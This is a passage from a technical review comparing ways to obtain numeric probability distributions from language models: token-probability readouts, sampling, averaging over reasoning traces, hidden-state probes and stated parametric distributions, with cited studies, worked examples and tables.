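Researchers often sample with other settings. For example, *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) used a temperature of 0.7 and nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9. At each step, nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches the threshold and drops the rest. The table shows how such settings affect the Celsius example, assuming that a single token holds the 0.20 of invalid probability after "1" and that the software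 discards invalid replies.

| Number | Temperature 1, all tokens | Temperature 0.5, all tokens | Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.070 | 0.009 | 0 |
| 18 | 0.233 | 0.288 | 0.250 |
| 19 | 0.233 | 0.288 | 0.250 |
| 20 | 0.279 | 0.287 | 0.300 |
| 21 | 0.186 | 0.128 | 0.200 |

At temperature 0.5, 18 and 19 (barely) overtake 20, because temperature acts on one token at a time and "1" is the most probable first token. If every number were a single token, the same temperature would square the probabilities and rescale them, and 20 would rise to 0.345. So one can't correct the frequencies by reversing the temperature formula on each number as a whole.

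Top-p removes 9, since "1" and "2" hold 0.90 of the probability at the first step. The result is the same as a readout from a list of two tokens. Requeima and colleagues found their forecasts' performance surprisingly insensitive to both settings. That doesn't mean the shape of the distribution stays the same, because cutting off a thin tail hardly moves the median.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which is about measuring accuracy on benchmarks, warns against lowering the temperature to make the samples less noisy. A lower temperature changes the model's behaviour, and it can reduce the noise within each question by adding bias or by making the questions differ more from each other.

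Retries are harmless if the software discards the whole reply and starts again, but redrawing only the invalid token is masking, which makes the frequencies converge to the locally normalised distribution. Discarding whole questions changes which questions are evaluated. Piskorz and colleagues kept a data series only if all 100 samples from Llama-2-7B were valid numbers. A series with a valid mass of 0.99 would pass that filter only 37 percent of the time, so the filter favours series on which the model almost never gives an invalid answer.

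Someone who wants to know what users of a product will see can apply the product's temperature, threshold and mask to the token probabilities at each step of the readout.

### Checking and timing the two methods

Requeima and colleagues compared their readout by eye with 1,000 samples per point and reported no measure of the distance between the two distributions. Such a measure would need careful interpretation, because sampling error alone produces some distance. With 20 equally probable bins, for example, 1,000 samples have an expected total variation distance of about 0.055 from the distribution they were drawn from.

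The two procedures also normalise differently. The sampling code retries until the reply is a number, which is global normalisation, while the scoring code masks everything except digits, the minus sign, the decimal point and the terminal token, so even unlimited samples may not match the readout exactly. The gap is probably tiny here, because the prompt is a long list of numbers and the model is unlikely to write anything else.

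They also timed both methods with Llama-2-7B on one consumer graphics card. With 10 known points in the prompt and 40 target points, sampling took 81 seconds and scoring took 1 second. With 50 known points, sampling took 259 seconds and scoring took 4 seconds. At their usual 50 samples per target, sampling produced 2,000 numbers in the 81-second run.

In the 1 second, the model scored only the true value at each of the 40 targets, which is much less than a full distribution. Scoring a grid of 100 candidates per target would mean 4,000 strings and take about 100 seconds at the same rate, longer than sampling took, though caching the prompt would make it much faster. The 1-second figure is still fair for grading forecasts with the log score, which depends only on the probability of the true value.

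Sampling time also grows more slowly than the number of samples, because a graphics processor can draw many at once. Piskorz and colleagues measured 1.59 seconds for one sample from Llama-2-7B and 3.28 seconds for 100, on a faster processor.

### How many samples it takes

Sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of samples. To get a standard error equal to a fraction $r$ of the probability $p$ itself, one needs

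$$n=\frac{1-p}{p\,r^2}$$

samples. For rare outcomes this number is very large:

| Probability | Standard error with 100 samples | Samples for a 10 percent relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.030 | 900 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 9,900 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 99,900 |

With 100 samples, the estimate of a 0.01 probability has a standard error of about 0.01. A readout has no sampling error, so it is better for the extremes of a distribution. It is also better for log scores, because a sampled estimate gets an infinite penalty if the actual outcome never appeared among the samples.

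Sampling estimates the middle of the distribution well. The standard error of the mean of $n$ samples is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt n$, so in the Celsius example 100 samples give the mean to within about 0.3 degrees. For a bell curve, the standard error of the median is 1.25 times that of the mean, and the standard error of the 2.5 percent point is 2.7 times as large as the mean's.

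Unlike the readout, sampling also works when an interface hides tokens or when the number doesn't come at a fixed place in the reply. It also handles several quantities at once, since one long sample can contain a value for every day of a month, while the number of combinations on a grid grows exponentially with the number of days.

### When the model reasons first

If a reasoning model gets the question $x$, writes the chain of thought (or trace) $z$ and gives the answer $y$, the probability of the answer is a sum over every trace the model might write:

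$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_z P(z\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,z)$$

*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) distinguishes this sum from the probability the model gives to $y$ when it answers without thinking. A readout after one trace $z$ gives a third quantity, $P(y\mid x,z)$.

Suppose a model is asked for tomorrow's high in Chicago as a cold front approaches. In half of its reasoning traces, it predicts that the front will arrive early, then gives "48" a probability of 0.98 and "66" a probability of 0.02. In the other half, it predicts that the front will not arrive early, and the probabilities are reversed. Averaged over all traces, 48 and 66 each have a probability of 0.50, but a readout after any single trace gives one of them 0.98.

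There are too many possible traces to list, so we can only estimate the sum by sampling. Token probabilities are still useful for the last step, from trace to answer.

### Averaging readouts over traces

With $m$ traces, one can estimate the probability of an answer $y$ by letting the model finish each trace and taking the fraction that give $y$, or by reading $q(z) = P(y\mid x,z)$ at the end of each trace $z$ and averaging. Both estimates have expected value $P$, the average of $q(z)$ over all traces, but their variances differ.

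When we count, each trace contributes a 1 if the final answer is $y$ and a 0 otherwise. The variance of that contribution is $P(1-P)$, and the law of total variance splits it in two:

$$P(1-P)=\mathrm{Var}\big(q(z)\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[q(z)\,(1-q(z))\big]$$

The term $\mathrm{Var}(q(z))$ comes from differences between traces. The other term comes from the random draw of an answer once the trace is finished. A readout replaces that draw with its exact probability, so only the differences between traces remain:

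$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{count}}=\frac{P(1-P)}{m},\qquad \mathrm{Var}_{\text{average}}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q(z))}{m}$$

The average never has the higher variance, because $q(1-q)$ is never negative. Statisticians call this step Rao–Blackwellisation. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) uses it to estimate the entropy (a measure of how spread out a distribution is) of a model's next several tokens. Two to four sampled continuations were enough for a stable estimate.

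How much one gains depends on how firmly each trace settles the answer. The next table gives the standard error for the probability of 48 with 20 traces, when half the traces favour 48 and half favour 66:

| Probability of 48 after a trace | Counting answers | Averaging readouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 or 0.02 | 0.112 | 0.107 |
| 0.80 or 0.20 | 0.112 | 0.067 |
| 0.60 or 0.40 | 0.112 | 0.022 |

Averaging over 20 traces is as accurate as counting 500 answers in the bottom row, but only 22 in the top row. If $q(z)$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, averaging removes two thirds of the variance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives the same fraction for benchmarks without reasoning, with questions in place of traces.

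Drawing more answers from the same trace is no substitute for more traces. With $k$ answers from each of $m$ traces, the variance is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q(z))}{m}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[q(z)(1-q(z))]}{mk}$$

and a large $k$ shrinks only the second part. A readout is the limit of infinite $k$, at the cost of a few extra tokens after a trace that may have taken thousands. So if token probabilities are available, there is hardly ever a reason to count instead.

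To account for invalid answers, one should average the raw probabilities over the traces and then divide once by the average valid mass. Rescaling each trace separately gives a trace with a valid mass of 0.10 as much influence as one with 0.90, even though the model would give a valid answer nine times as often after the second.

### How sharply answers concentrate after reasoning

Averaging gains little if most traces end with nearly all the probability on one answer, and research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that this is common. The evidence closest to a numeric readout comes from models that score other models' answers. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that a chain of thought often sharpens the distribution over scores, so its mean is close to its most probable value. Leaving out the reasoning widened the distribution and often improved the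 judgements, especially when the researchers used the mean.

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, gave seven models more than 15,000 exam questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen option in all seven, and raised it more for wrong answers than for right ones. Switching to better-supported options doesn't fully explain the increase, because even on the questions where a model chose the same option both ways, the average gap between probability and accuracy grew for every model, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o.

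*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) explains the effect as implicit answer conditioning. As the reasoning trace approaches a conclusion, the answer becomes easy to predict from the trace, whether or not it is correct. In one example, a model has to read a length of 2 inches from an image. It answers 3 inches both with and without reasoning, but the probability of that answer rises as the reasoning converges and ends higher than it was without reasoning.

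They tested models that take both images and text, and measured how well different scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Scores based on the answer's token probabilities generally got worse at this after reasoning, even where accuracy improved. Agreement among 10 sampled answers stayed reliable and often improved. We would expect this from the sum over traces, because each sampled answer comes with its own trace, so the count reflects disagreement between traces.

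The collapse doesn't occur in every model or task. In *When Thinking Hurts*, Singal (2026) asked models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whether an object was present in an image, and tested whether the entropy of the answer could pick out a false "yes". On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a Qwen model without reasoning scored 0.899 and its reasoning counterpart scored 0.492. A reasoning model from the GLM family scored 0.716 on the same 1,000 questions. In a small pilot with 77 numeric answers, the Qwen reasoning model scored 0.682. There were few errors (34 false "yes" answers for the Qwen reasoning model), and Singal always took the most probable token, so the results may differ for sampled traces.

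A trace can settle the outcome long before it ends. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) cut traces off after a fifth of their length and let the models continue them in different ways. The variance in whether the model complied with a request or refused it was already below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.2 corresponds to a split of about 95 to 5. Numerical answers may behave differently, since an early plan can fix the method of a calculation without fixing the result.

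Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues tracked the whole distribution over final answers during reasoning, in 16 open models on mathematics and science questions. Every 16 tokens, they drew 16 continuations and counted the final answers. In one example, 12 is the most probable answer at first, and then probability moves to 18. At higher temperatures, the continuations reached a wider range of answers, and one answer became permanently dominant later. Sixteen samples can easily miss unlikely answers, since an answer with a probability of 5 percent is missing from 44 percent of such sets. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 and top-p of 0.9 also makes the distributions narrower than the models' own.

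Most of these models are small by current standards, and few of the questions ask for an uncertain quantity such as tomorrow's temperature. If the pattern carries over to larger models and such quantities, the readout loses its main advantage on reasoning models. When every trace ends in near certainty, estimating a probability of 0.01 to within a tenth of its value takes about 9,900 traces, the same as plain counting. At 1,000 tokens per trace, that is almost 10 million tokens for one question.

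Switching off the reasoning avoids this extra computation but gives a different distribution, which may be worse. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models problems about fictional proteins in which the correct probabilities follow exactly from the evidence in the prompt. Without reasoning, the models' probabilities were far from the correct ones after only a few pieces of evidence. With reasoning, recent models came very close in the simpler version of the task. For a question that takes several steps to work out, sampling a moderate number of reasoning traces is probably better than reading out an exact distribution without reasoning.

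### Predicting the distribution from hidden states

Piskorz and colleagues use small networks, called probes, to predict the model's distribution from its internal activations (hidden states) after a single pass over the prompt. This avoids both sampling and multi-step readouts.

Llama-2-7B had to continue series of 3 to 40 numbers from synthetic functions, such as sine waves, with varying amounts of noise. The researchers drew 100 samples of the next number for each series. The probe took the hidden states of the last eight layers at the final token, 32,768 values in all. One part predicted the order of magnitude of the answer and another predicted the value at that scale. This split keeps the largest numbers from dominating the training.

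Separate probes predicted the mean, the median and the number the model would write under greedy decoding. They got the order of magnitude right more than 90 percent of the time, although a number's length becomes clear only near its end when each digit is a token. On series between −1 and 1, the errors were well below those of two simple guesses:

| Target | Probe, mean squared error | Guessing the series average | Guessing the last value |
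|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the samples | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.087 |
| Greedy answer | 0.015 | 0.065 | 0.109 |

The probe for the mean predicted the true next value about as accurately as the average of 20 to 25 samples. The probe took 0.034 seconds, while drawing 100 samples took 3.28 seconds.

To predict quantiles, the researchers trained the probe with a penalty that weights underestimates and overestimates differently. For the 95 percent point, a sample above the prediction adds 19 times as much to the penalty per unit of distance as a sample below it, so the average penalty is lowest when 95 percent of the samples lie below the prediction. On synthetic data of four different scales, the predicted 50 percent intervals contained 48 to 53 percent of the model's samples, the 90 percent intervals about 91 percent, and the 95 percent intervals 95 to 96 percent.

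These are averages, so an interval that is too wide for one series can offset one that is too narrow for another. The individual quantiles were less accurate. On the series between −1 and 1, the predicted median was off by 0.05 on average, but the 2.5 percent point was off by 0.58. Some of that error comes from the samples, because the lowest 2.5 percent of 100 samples is only two or three numbers. The samples also came from a sampler with a top-p of 0.95 and a mask that allowed only digits, signs and the decimal point. The probe therefore learned a distribution with trimmed tails and can't replace a readout for rare outcomes.

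Transfer to new data was partial. The researchers collected about 45,000 real series from 31 data sets, such as births in the United States and numbers of air passengers, and measured how many samples fell inside the 90 percent intervals:

| Training data | Samples inside the 90 percent interval |
|---|---|
| Other series from the same real data sets | 88.5% |
| Different real data sets | 82.1% |
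| Synthetic series only | 67.7% |

They suspect that the range of magnitudes is the main obstacle, since the samples for the real data ran from thousandths to tens of trillions. A probe also works only for the model it was trained on, and it needs access to hidden states, which rules out commercial interfaces. Preparing a probe took up to 10 hours of sampling for each scale of data and up to 4 hours of training. Each forecast then saves about 3.2 seconds, so it takes roughly 15,000 forecasts on similar data to make up for the full 14 hours.

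## How does it compare with asking the model to state a distribution?

A model asked for tomorrow's high in Chicago might state its distribution as "normal, mean 59, standard deviation 9". Asking a model for a family of curves and its parameters is called parametric elicitation. It suits continuous quantities because two numbers describe the whole curve.

### A family and its parameters

Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OpenEstimate*, let models choose among three families. The normal distribution suits symmetric quantities such as average wages. The beta distribution suits proportions, which lie between 0 and 1. Its two parameters act like counts of cases with and without some property, so Beta(30, 70) has a mean of 30 percent, and Beta(3, 7) has the same mean with a much wider spread. The log-normal distribution suits positive quantities with a long upper tail, such as startup valuations.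 If the logarithm of the quantity has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\text{median}=e^{\mu},\qquad \text{mean}=e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}$$

With a median of 30 dollars and $\sigma=0.5$, the mean is 34 dollars and about 95 percent of the probability lies between 11 and 82 dollars. If a model confuses dollars with log dollars and writes $\mu=30$ instead of 3.4, it has stated a median of about 10 trillion dollars. Renda and colleagues warn against this mistake in the prompt, and against mistakes with units. Llama 3.1 8B still got the units wrong, and its errors were so large that the researchers left it out of part of the analysis.

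Parametric elicitation has practical advantages over a readout. It needs only one call and works through any interface, including those that return no token probabilities. It also works after reasoning. If the model concludes in its chain of thought that a cold front could arrive early or late, it can state a wide distribution, whereas a readout at the end of the same chain often puts nearly all the probability on one number.

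A stated distribution can also go straight into a Bayesian calculation as a prior, which describes what one knows before seeing the data. Suppose individual measurements have standard deviation $d$, and the prior for their average is normal with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. After $n$ observations with average $\bar x$, the estimate is

$$\frac{k\,m+n\,\bar x}{k+n},\qquad k=\frac{d^2}{s^2}$$

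The prior therefore counts as $k$ extra observations, so an overconfident prior can outweigh real data. If people's weights have a standard deviation of 20 kg and the model states an average of 85 kg with a standard deviation of 4 kg, the prior counts as 25 people. Weighing five people who average 95 kg then raises the estimate only to 86.7 kg. With a stated standard deviation of 9 kg, the prior would count as about five people and the estimate would rise to 90 kg.

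The main limitation of a stated distribution is its shape. Normal and log-normal curves have one peak, so neither can describe the cold-front forecast, which has peaks at 48 and 66°F. Quantiles do a little better. The forecast's 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95 percent points are 47, 48, 65, 66 and 67°F, which suggest a gap between 48 and 65, but joining them with straight lines would spread a quarter of the probability over that nearly empty stretch. A table or a mixture of two bell curves would describe the forecast properly, but someone has to think of asking for one.

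### What a stated prior is worth

To test stated priors, Renda and colleagues needed questions with known answers that models couldn't have memorised. They computed 178 averages for randomly chosen subgroups, using data on salaries from the job site Glassdoor, company funding from PitchBook and health from NHANES, a large American survey. One example is the average weight of adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above some threshold. In the prompt, they told the model to describe its uncertainty about the average and to ignore the variation between individuals.

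They compared the priors of six models with a simpler method, drawing a few cases from the subgroup and starting from a nearly flat prior. Overall, they concluded that a model's prior is about as informative as five cases. The next table shows how much this varies, giving the share of statistics for which the mean of o4-mini's prior was closer to the truth than an estimate from a sample.

| Subject | 5 cases | 10 cases | 20 cases | 30 cases |
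|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 37% | 22% | 13% | 9% |
| Company funding | 51% | 51% | 49% | 51% |
| Health | 74% | 60% | 47% | 38% |

For salaries, five job postings usually gave better estimates than the model's prior. For health, the prior was about as good as a sample of 10 to 20 people. For company funding, the sample size made no difference, perhaps because a few enormous deals dominate the averages, so even 30 companies are a poor guide. The prior was more useful when combined with data. When Renda and colleagues added it to five cases, the combined estimates were better than those from the five cases alone for about 70 percent of the statistics in each subject.

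The models do less well on CRPS, which also depends on the width of the prior. The only result better than the five-case baseline was o3-mini's on company funding, by 1 percent. On salaries, the best model's CRPS was 2.4 times the baseline's.

All the model families tended to overestimate, with more than a quarter of the true values falling in the lowest quarter of the stated distributions. For company funding, the best models' distributions were too narrow. It took three standard deviations on either side of the mean to cover 80 percent of the true values, while a calibrated normal distribution needs 1.28. For salaries, the distributions were if anything too wide.

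The widths of a model's stated priors can be wrong on average and still be useful, if the model states wider priors for harder questions. It did so for health questions, but not reliably for questions about salaries or funding. A narrow prior is therefore weak evidence of accuracy unless you have checked the model on similar questions.

Renda and colleagues asked GPT-4o and o4-mini to state a distribution in three formats: its parameters, five quantiles, or a mean and standard deviation. The results were of similar quality in all three. Changing the system prompt, the temperature or the amount of reasoning didn't help much either. The models are from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. The study didn't read distributions from token probabilities, so we don't know whether that would have been more accurate on the same 178 questions.

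### Putting stated priors to use

Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025), in *AutoElicit*, use stated distributions as priors in medical prediction. Their predictors are linear models, which multiply each measurement by a weight and add up the results. For each weight they ask a language model for a mean and a standard deviation, repeat the request with 100 wordings of the task, and mix the 100 bell curves. A mixture can have several peaks, which relaxes the limit on shape. It also accounts for disagreement between calls. If all the curves count equally, and call $i$ gives mean $m_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$, the variance of the mixture is

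$$\text{average of } s_i^2\;+\;\text{variance of the } m_i$$

If every stated distribution has a standard deviation of 3, and their means have a standard deviation of 4 across calls, the mixture has a standard deviation of 5.

Their most convincing test used private data from home sensors to detect urinary tract infections in people with dementia. Labelling is slow because a healthcare professional has to analyse a urine sample. With the stated priors, the predictor reached its peak accuracy after about 15 labels, 220 days earlier in the study than with an uninformative prior.

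Capstick and colleagues also checked whether a model's stated prior agrees with its predictions. They had the model predict outcomes for made-up measurements, fitted a linear model to those predictions, and treated the fitted weights as draws from an implied prior. The implied priors were less informative than the stated ones. This compares stated and generated answers on continuous quantities only indirectly, because the researchers fitted the weights to numbers the model wrote out and didn't use token probabilities.

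*Had enough of experts?*, by Selby, Spriestersbach and colleagues, compared models' priors with more established sources. According to Renda and colleagues, these were historical records, such as December temperature and rainfall in particular cities, and priors that human experts had given in psychology studies. The weather records are the stricter test, since a model can agree with experts who are wrong.

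In *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the language model reads one piece of evidence at a time and gives a value and a label for the strength of the evidence. The label helps to set a standard deviation. A formula, rather than the model, then produces the final forecast by combining the values with a prior, as in the weighing example. Anyone can delete a piece of evidence and see how the forecast changes. Given the same evidence, this method did better on most measures than asking the model to read everything and state a forecast with a range.

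### Round numbers and unstable tails

Models use very few different values when they state probabilities. Beyazit, Navaneet and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Fine-Grained Operating Points for Black-Box LLMs*, asked three models for the probability that each case in 11 yes-or-no data sets belonged to a given class. Across all the data, Claude 3 Sonnet gave 16 different probabilities, a Qwen model 21 and Amazon's Nova Pro 23, mostly ending in 0 or 5. Reading the probability of the Qwen model's yes-or-no token instead gave 41,671 different values.

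The difference matters when setting a threshold. Suppose a bank blocks payments above some probability of fraud and wants 95 percent of the blocked payments to be fraudulent. By Beyazit and colleagues' measure, the bank could adjust that percentage in steps of about 0.1 percentage points with token probabilities, but only in steps of 8 to 13 points with stated probabilities. With stated probabilities, it may therefore find no threshold close to its target.

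When increasingly detailed instructions asked the Qwen model for more precision, the number of different values it gave rose from 28 to 179, but its probabilities became worse at separating the two classes. The separation score fell from 0.792 to 0.663, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Rounding affects whole distributions too. In a table of whole percentages, an outcome with a 0.3 percent chance gets 0 or 1 percent. If the model states a mean and a standard deviation, the probability of a rare outcome depends on the chosen family of distributions, and a small change in the rounded standard deviation can change that probability a lot. For a normal distribution, the chance of landing more than 15 degrees above the mean is 0.13 percent with a standard deviation of 5 and 0.62 percent with a standard deviation of 6.

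Token probabilities can refine a stated number. When a model writes "95" as its confidence in an answer, it has also computed probabilities for other digits. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) describes a method that averages the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the first digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, and the digit after the 9 is 5 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. The average tens digit is 8.7 and the average units digit is 3, so the refined confidence is 87 + 3 = 90.

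This calculation treats the two digits as independent because a commercial interface returns probabilities only for the units digits that could follow the 9 the model wrote. If the digit after an 8 is 5 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, the correct average is 90.45. The approximation seems good enough for ranking answers by confidence, since the refined numbers did about as well as the strongest alternative, which samples several stated confidences.

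Stated distributions also change from call to call, because the model samples the text of each one. A readout of the same prompt changes only through rounding errors. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* asked models to divide probability among 300 airports for a traveller leaving Indianapolis. Even at a temperature of 0.2, Llama-3.3-70B gave some probability to 19 airports in one call and to 32 across twenty calls. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the count rose from 29 to 100. The results for the most probable destinations stabilised quickly, so averaging a few calls gives a fair estimate for those destinations but not for the unlikely ones.

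### Tests over options and survey answers

In the coin test, stated distributions came closer to the coin's bias than token probabilities did. Meister and colleagues also had the model write 30 flips in one reply, and these sequences came closer to the bias than the token probabilities for a single flip. This may be because each flip can depend on the earlier ones, so a run of heads can prompt a tail.

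In their main experiment, the models had to estimate the distribution of answers that groups such as Republicans or women give to multiple-choice questions about politics, world affairs and books. Some prompts only named the group, while others added the group's real answers to five similar questions. The table shows the mean total variation distance from the human answers, where lower is better.

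| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated distribution | 0.229 | 0.291 | 0.244 |
| 30 answers written in one reply | 0.278 | 0.318 | 0.328 |
| Token probabilities | 0.550 | 0.455 | 0.495 |
| Token probabilities after temperature scaling | 0.273 | 0.296 | 0.469 |

The raw token probabilities of all three models scored worse than a uniform guess, which gives every option equal probability and scores 0.363. The written sequences are at a disadvantage in this comparison because even 30 draws from the correct distribution would be off by 0.115 on average.

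Temperature scaling flattens or sharpens the token probabilities by a fitted factor. It closed 86 percent of the gap between GPT-4's token probabilities and its stated distributions, but only 10 percent of the gap for Llama. GPT-4's probabilities seem to have been mostly too sharp, which is common after instruction tuning. Llama's were wrong in ways that flattening can't fix, such as favouring the wrong options.

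These models date from 2023 and 2024, but researchers still use the result to choose a method. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), for example, uses stated distributions because they did best in this comparison.

*BehaviorBench* covers newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. It compares stated distributions with simulated ones, which the researchers produce by prompting the model about one person at a time and pooling the answers. Simulation is a form of sampling, so this does not test readouts. In one task, models predict answers to a personality questionnaire on a five-point scale. When the simulation prompts gave only each person's demographics, the stated distribution was closer to the human one for all 13 general-purpose models tested both ways. For Claude Opus 5, the Wasserstein distance from the human distribution was 0.36 points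 for the stated distribution and 0.73 for the simulated one.

The result reversed when the simulation prompts also included each person's answers to the other 49 questions. Simulation was then closer for 12 of the 13 models. For Claude Opus 5, the distance was 0.34 for simulation and 0.39 for the stated distribution. Stating a distribution thus seems best when the model has only general knowledge. When it has detailed information about each person, the pooled answers vary because of real differences between people.

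The airport researchers ran a small pilot that comes close to comparing all three methods. In 300 trials, they asked Llama-3.3-70B to name one destination from Indianapolis. At a temperature of 0.2, every answer was Chicago O'Hare. At a temperature of 1, 97 percent of the answers were O'Hare and the rest were Midway, Chicago's other airport. Reading the token probabilities at temperature 1 would presumably give a similar split.

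The stated distributions covered 35 destinations at the lower temperature and 34 at the higher one. (In the text, the 35 come from a single call, but the accompanying table counts them over 20 calls.) Measured by entropy, which is a fairer comparison than a count of destinations, the stated distributions at temperature 1 were about as spread out as a uniform choice among 19 airports, compared with about 1.1 for the single answers.

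That shows breadth but not accuracy, because the researchers had no data on where travellers from Indianapolis actually go. Stated distributions also differed widely between models. Llama models of different sizes agreed on the same top five destinations in fewer than 13 percent of cases, so most of the models must have been wrong about at least one of the five.

### Tests over numbers

*BehaviorBench* also includes numeric tasks. In one, the model predicts people's first moves in economic games, such as how much money a player gives to a stranger. For all 13 models, the stated distribution was closer to the human moves than the simulated one. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5.6 Sol's average distance from the human moves was 6.5 for stated distributions and 24.9 for simulated ones. Chance variation between groups of players would alone produce a distance of 2.0.

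These moves are numbers, but they are also choices, and models have read a great deal about how people play such games. Age is closer to an ordinary measured quantity. When 13 models predicted the ages of people who had taken an online personality test, 11 did worse by stating a distribution than by simulating one. GPT-4.1's stated distribution was off by 9.9 years on average, compared with 4.0 for its simulated one. The simulation prompts included each person's personality scores, which may have made the simulated distributions more accurate. The test takers were also young, with a median age of 22, and the models may have stated the ages of a more typical population.

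Training also affects the comparison. Centaur-70B, which its developers trained on records of psychology experiments, had a distance of 16.9 on the economic games when it simulated players one at a time and 32.3 when it stated a distribution. A model can learn to imitate individual participants without being good at describing a group of them.

*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a readout with a written number on the same forecasting problems. A model read a short note about a passage and used it to answer a multiple-choice question. The same model then saw the note and the question and forecast how many of 100 such readers would answer correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The researchers averaged the readout over these five numbers and tested on 240 passages whether higher forecasts went with correct answers.

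The first readout failed. The prompt quoted the multiple-choice question, including its instruction to reply with a letter, and the models tended to answer that question first. In a related test of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, the median valid mass on the five permitted numbers was about $3\times10^{-15}$. Rescaling turned this into an ordinary-looking distribution that contained no useful information. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, the forecasts scored 0.493, where 0.5 is chance. Starting the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the score to 0.615.

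With this correction, the readout did better than the number the model wrote on its own, by an average of 0.077 across four models. The written numbers hardly varied. Qwen3-14B forecast 70 for 232 of the 240 passages. A readout can distinguish two passages even when 70 is the most probable number for both, because the probabilities of 50 and 90 can still differ between the passages.

The corrected readout was still a poor forecast. Its mean squared error for the Qwen3 models was 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.250 from forecasting 50 percent for every passage. The comparison is also with a single written number, so it doesn't show how well a full stated distribution would have done.

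A readout can still be useful when its valid mass is tiny. Guo and colleagues also asked the Qwen3 models whether proposed answers to trivia questions were true. The words "True" and "False" had a median combined probability of at most $5\times10^{-8}$, because the models were about to write an option's label instead. After rescaling, the probability of "True" separated right answers from wrong ones well, with a score of 0.860. A low valid mass is a reason to check the readout against outcomes before relying on it.

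### The prompt can decide the winner

The comparison can depend on where the researcher reads the token probabilities, even when the answers stay the same. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) had five open models answer questions from four data sets and state a probability that each answer was correct. They then kept the answers and stated probabilities fixed and recomputed each answer's token probability after different prompts. They scored both kinds of probability on how well they separate right answers from wrong ones.

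| Measure of confidence | Score |
|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.757 |

A researcher who used the bare question would conclude that models should state their confidence, but would conclude the opposite with the original prompt. Kim and Kang found a statistically clear reversal in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and data set.

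The average token probability also rose from 0.149 after the bare question to 0.732 after the original prompt. The first was usually lower than the models' accuracy and the second was always higher. Most of the change came from adding a request for a short guess. Moving the word "Answer:" from the question to the start of the reply had almost no effect. After a bare question, a chat model probably tends to answer in a full sentence, so it gives a short answer a low probability whether that answer is right or wrong.

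The protocol also affects stated probabilities. When Kim and Kang supplied an answer and had the model state only its probability, the stated probability barely distinguished a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, and the result depended on how they wrote the correct answer.

This experiment concerns confidence in one answer, not a distribution over numbers. But a numeric readout uses the same kind of token probabilities, so it is likely to be just as sensitive. A comparison with sampled or stated answers should use the prompt that produces the numbers.

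### A comparison that is still missing

No published study seems to compare readouts, samples and stated distributions on the same continuous quantities with known outcomes. Renda and colleagues tested only stated priors. Requeima and colleagues compared readouts with samples on temperatures and synthetic data, but didn't ask for stated distributions. The large advantage of stated distributions in opinion surveys may not carry over to quantities such as tomorrow's high temperature, because describing how answers vary across a population is a different task from expressing uncertainty about one number.

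A fair test would treat reasoning the same way for all three methods. Renda and colleagues' main prompt asks for detailed reasoning before the parameters, while a readout usually comes from a model that answers immediately. If the stated distributions did better, the reasoning alone could explain it. One could run each method without reasoning, then let the model write 20 chains of thought per question and average the readouts and the stated distributions separately over those same 20 chains.

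CRPS is a safer score for this comparison than the log score, and it works for tables, curves and samples. The log score would partly measure the format, because a table of whole percentages can give the true value a probability of zero and a normal distribution can't. Someone with a few hundred past questions from their own field could run the test in an afternoon, as long as the outcomes became known after the model's training data ends.

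## How do number habits and instruction tuning distort the readout?

Even a readout with full coverage and correct endings can misrepresent a quantity. A model may give extra probability to particular numerals whatever the question, which puts spikes in the distribution. The whole distribution may also be too narrow or too wide.

### What a spike at 20 does to a forecast

In this invented example, the second column below is a well-calibrated forecast of tomorrow's high in Celsius. A model with a habit of writing "20" might follow this forecast 70 percent of the time and write 20 regardless of the weather the other 30 percent. An overconfident model might instead sharpen the forecast by cubing every probability and rescaling them to sum to 1, as a temperature of 1/3 would if each number were a single token. The last column applies the habit first and then the sharpening.

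| High (°C) | Good forecast | Habit | Sharpened | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 6% | 4.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 15 | 12% | 8.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| 16 | 20% | 14.0% | 25.4% | 5.7% |
| 17 | 24% | 16.8% | 43.9% | 9.8% |
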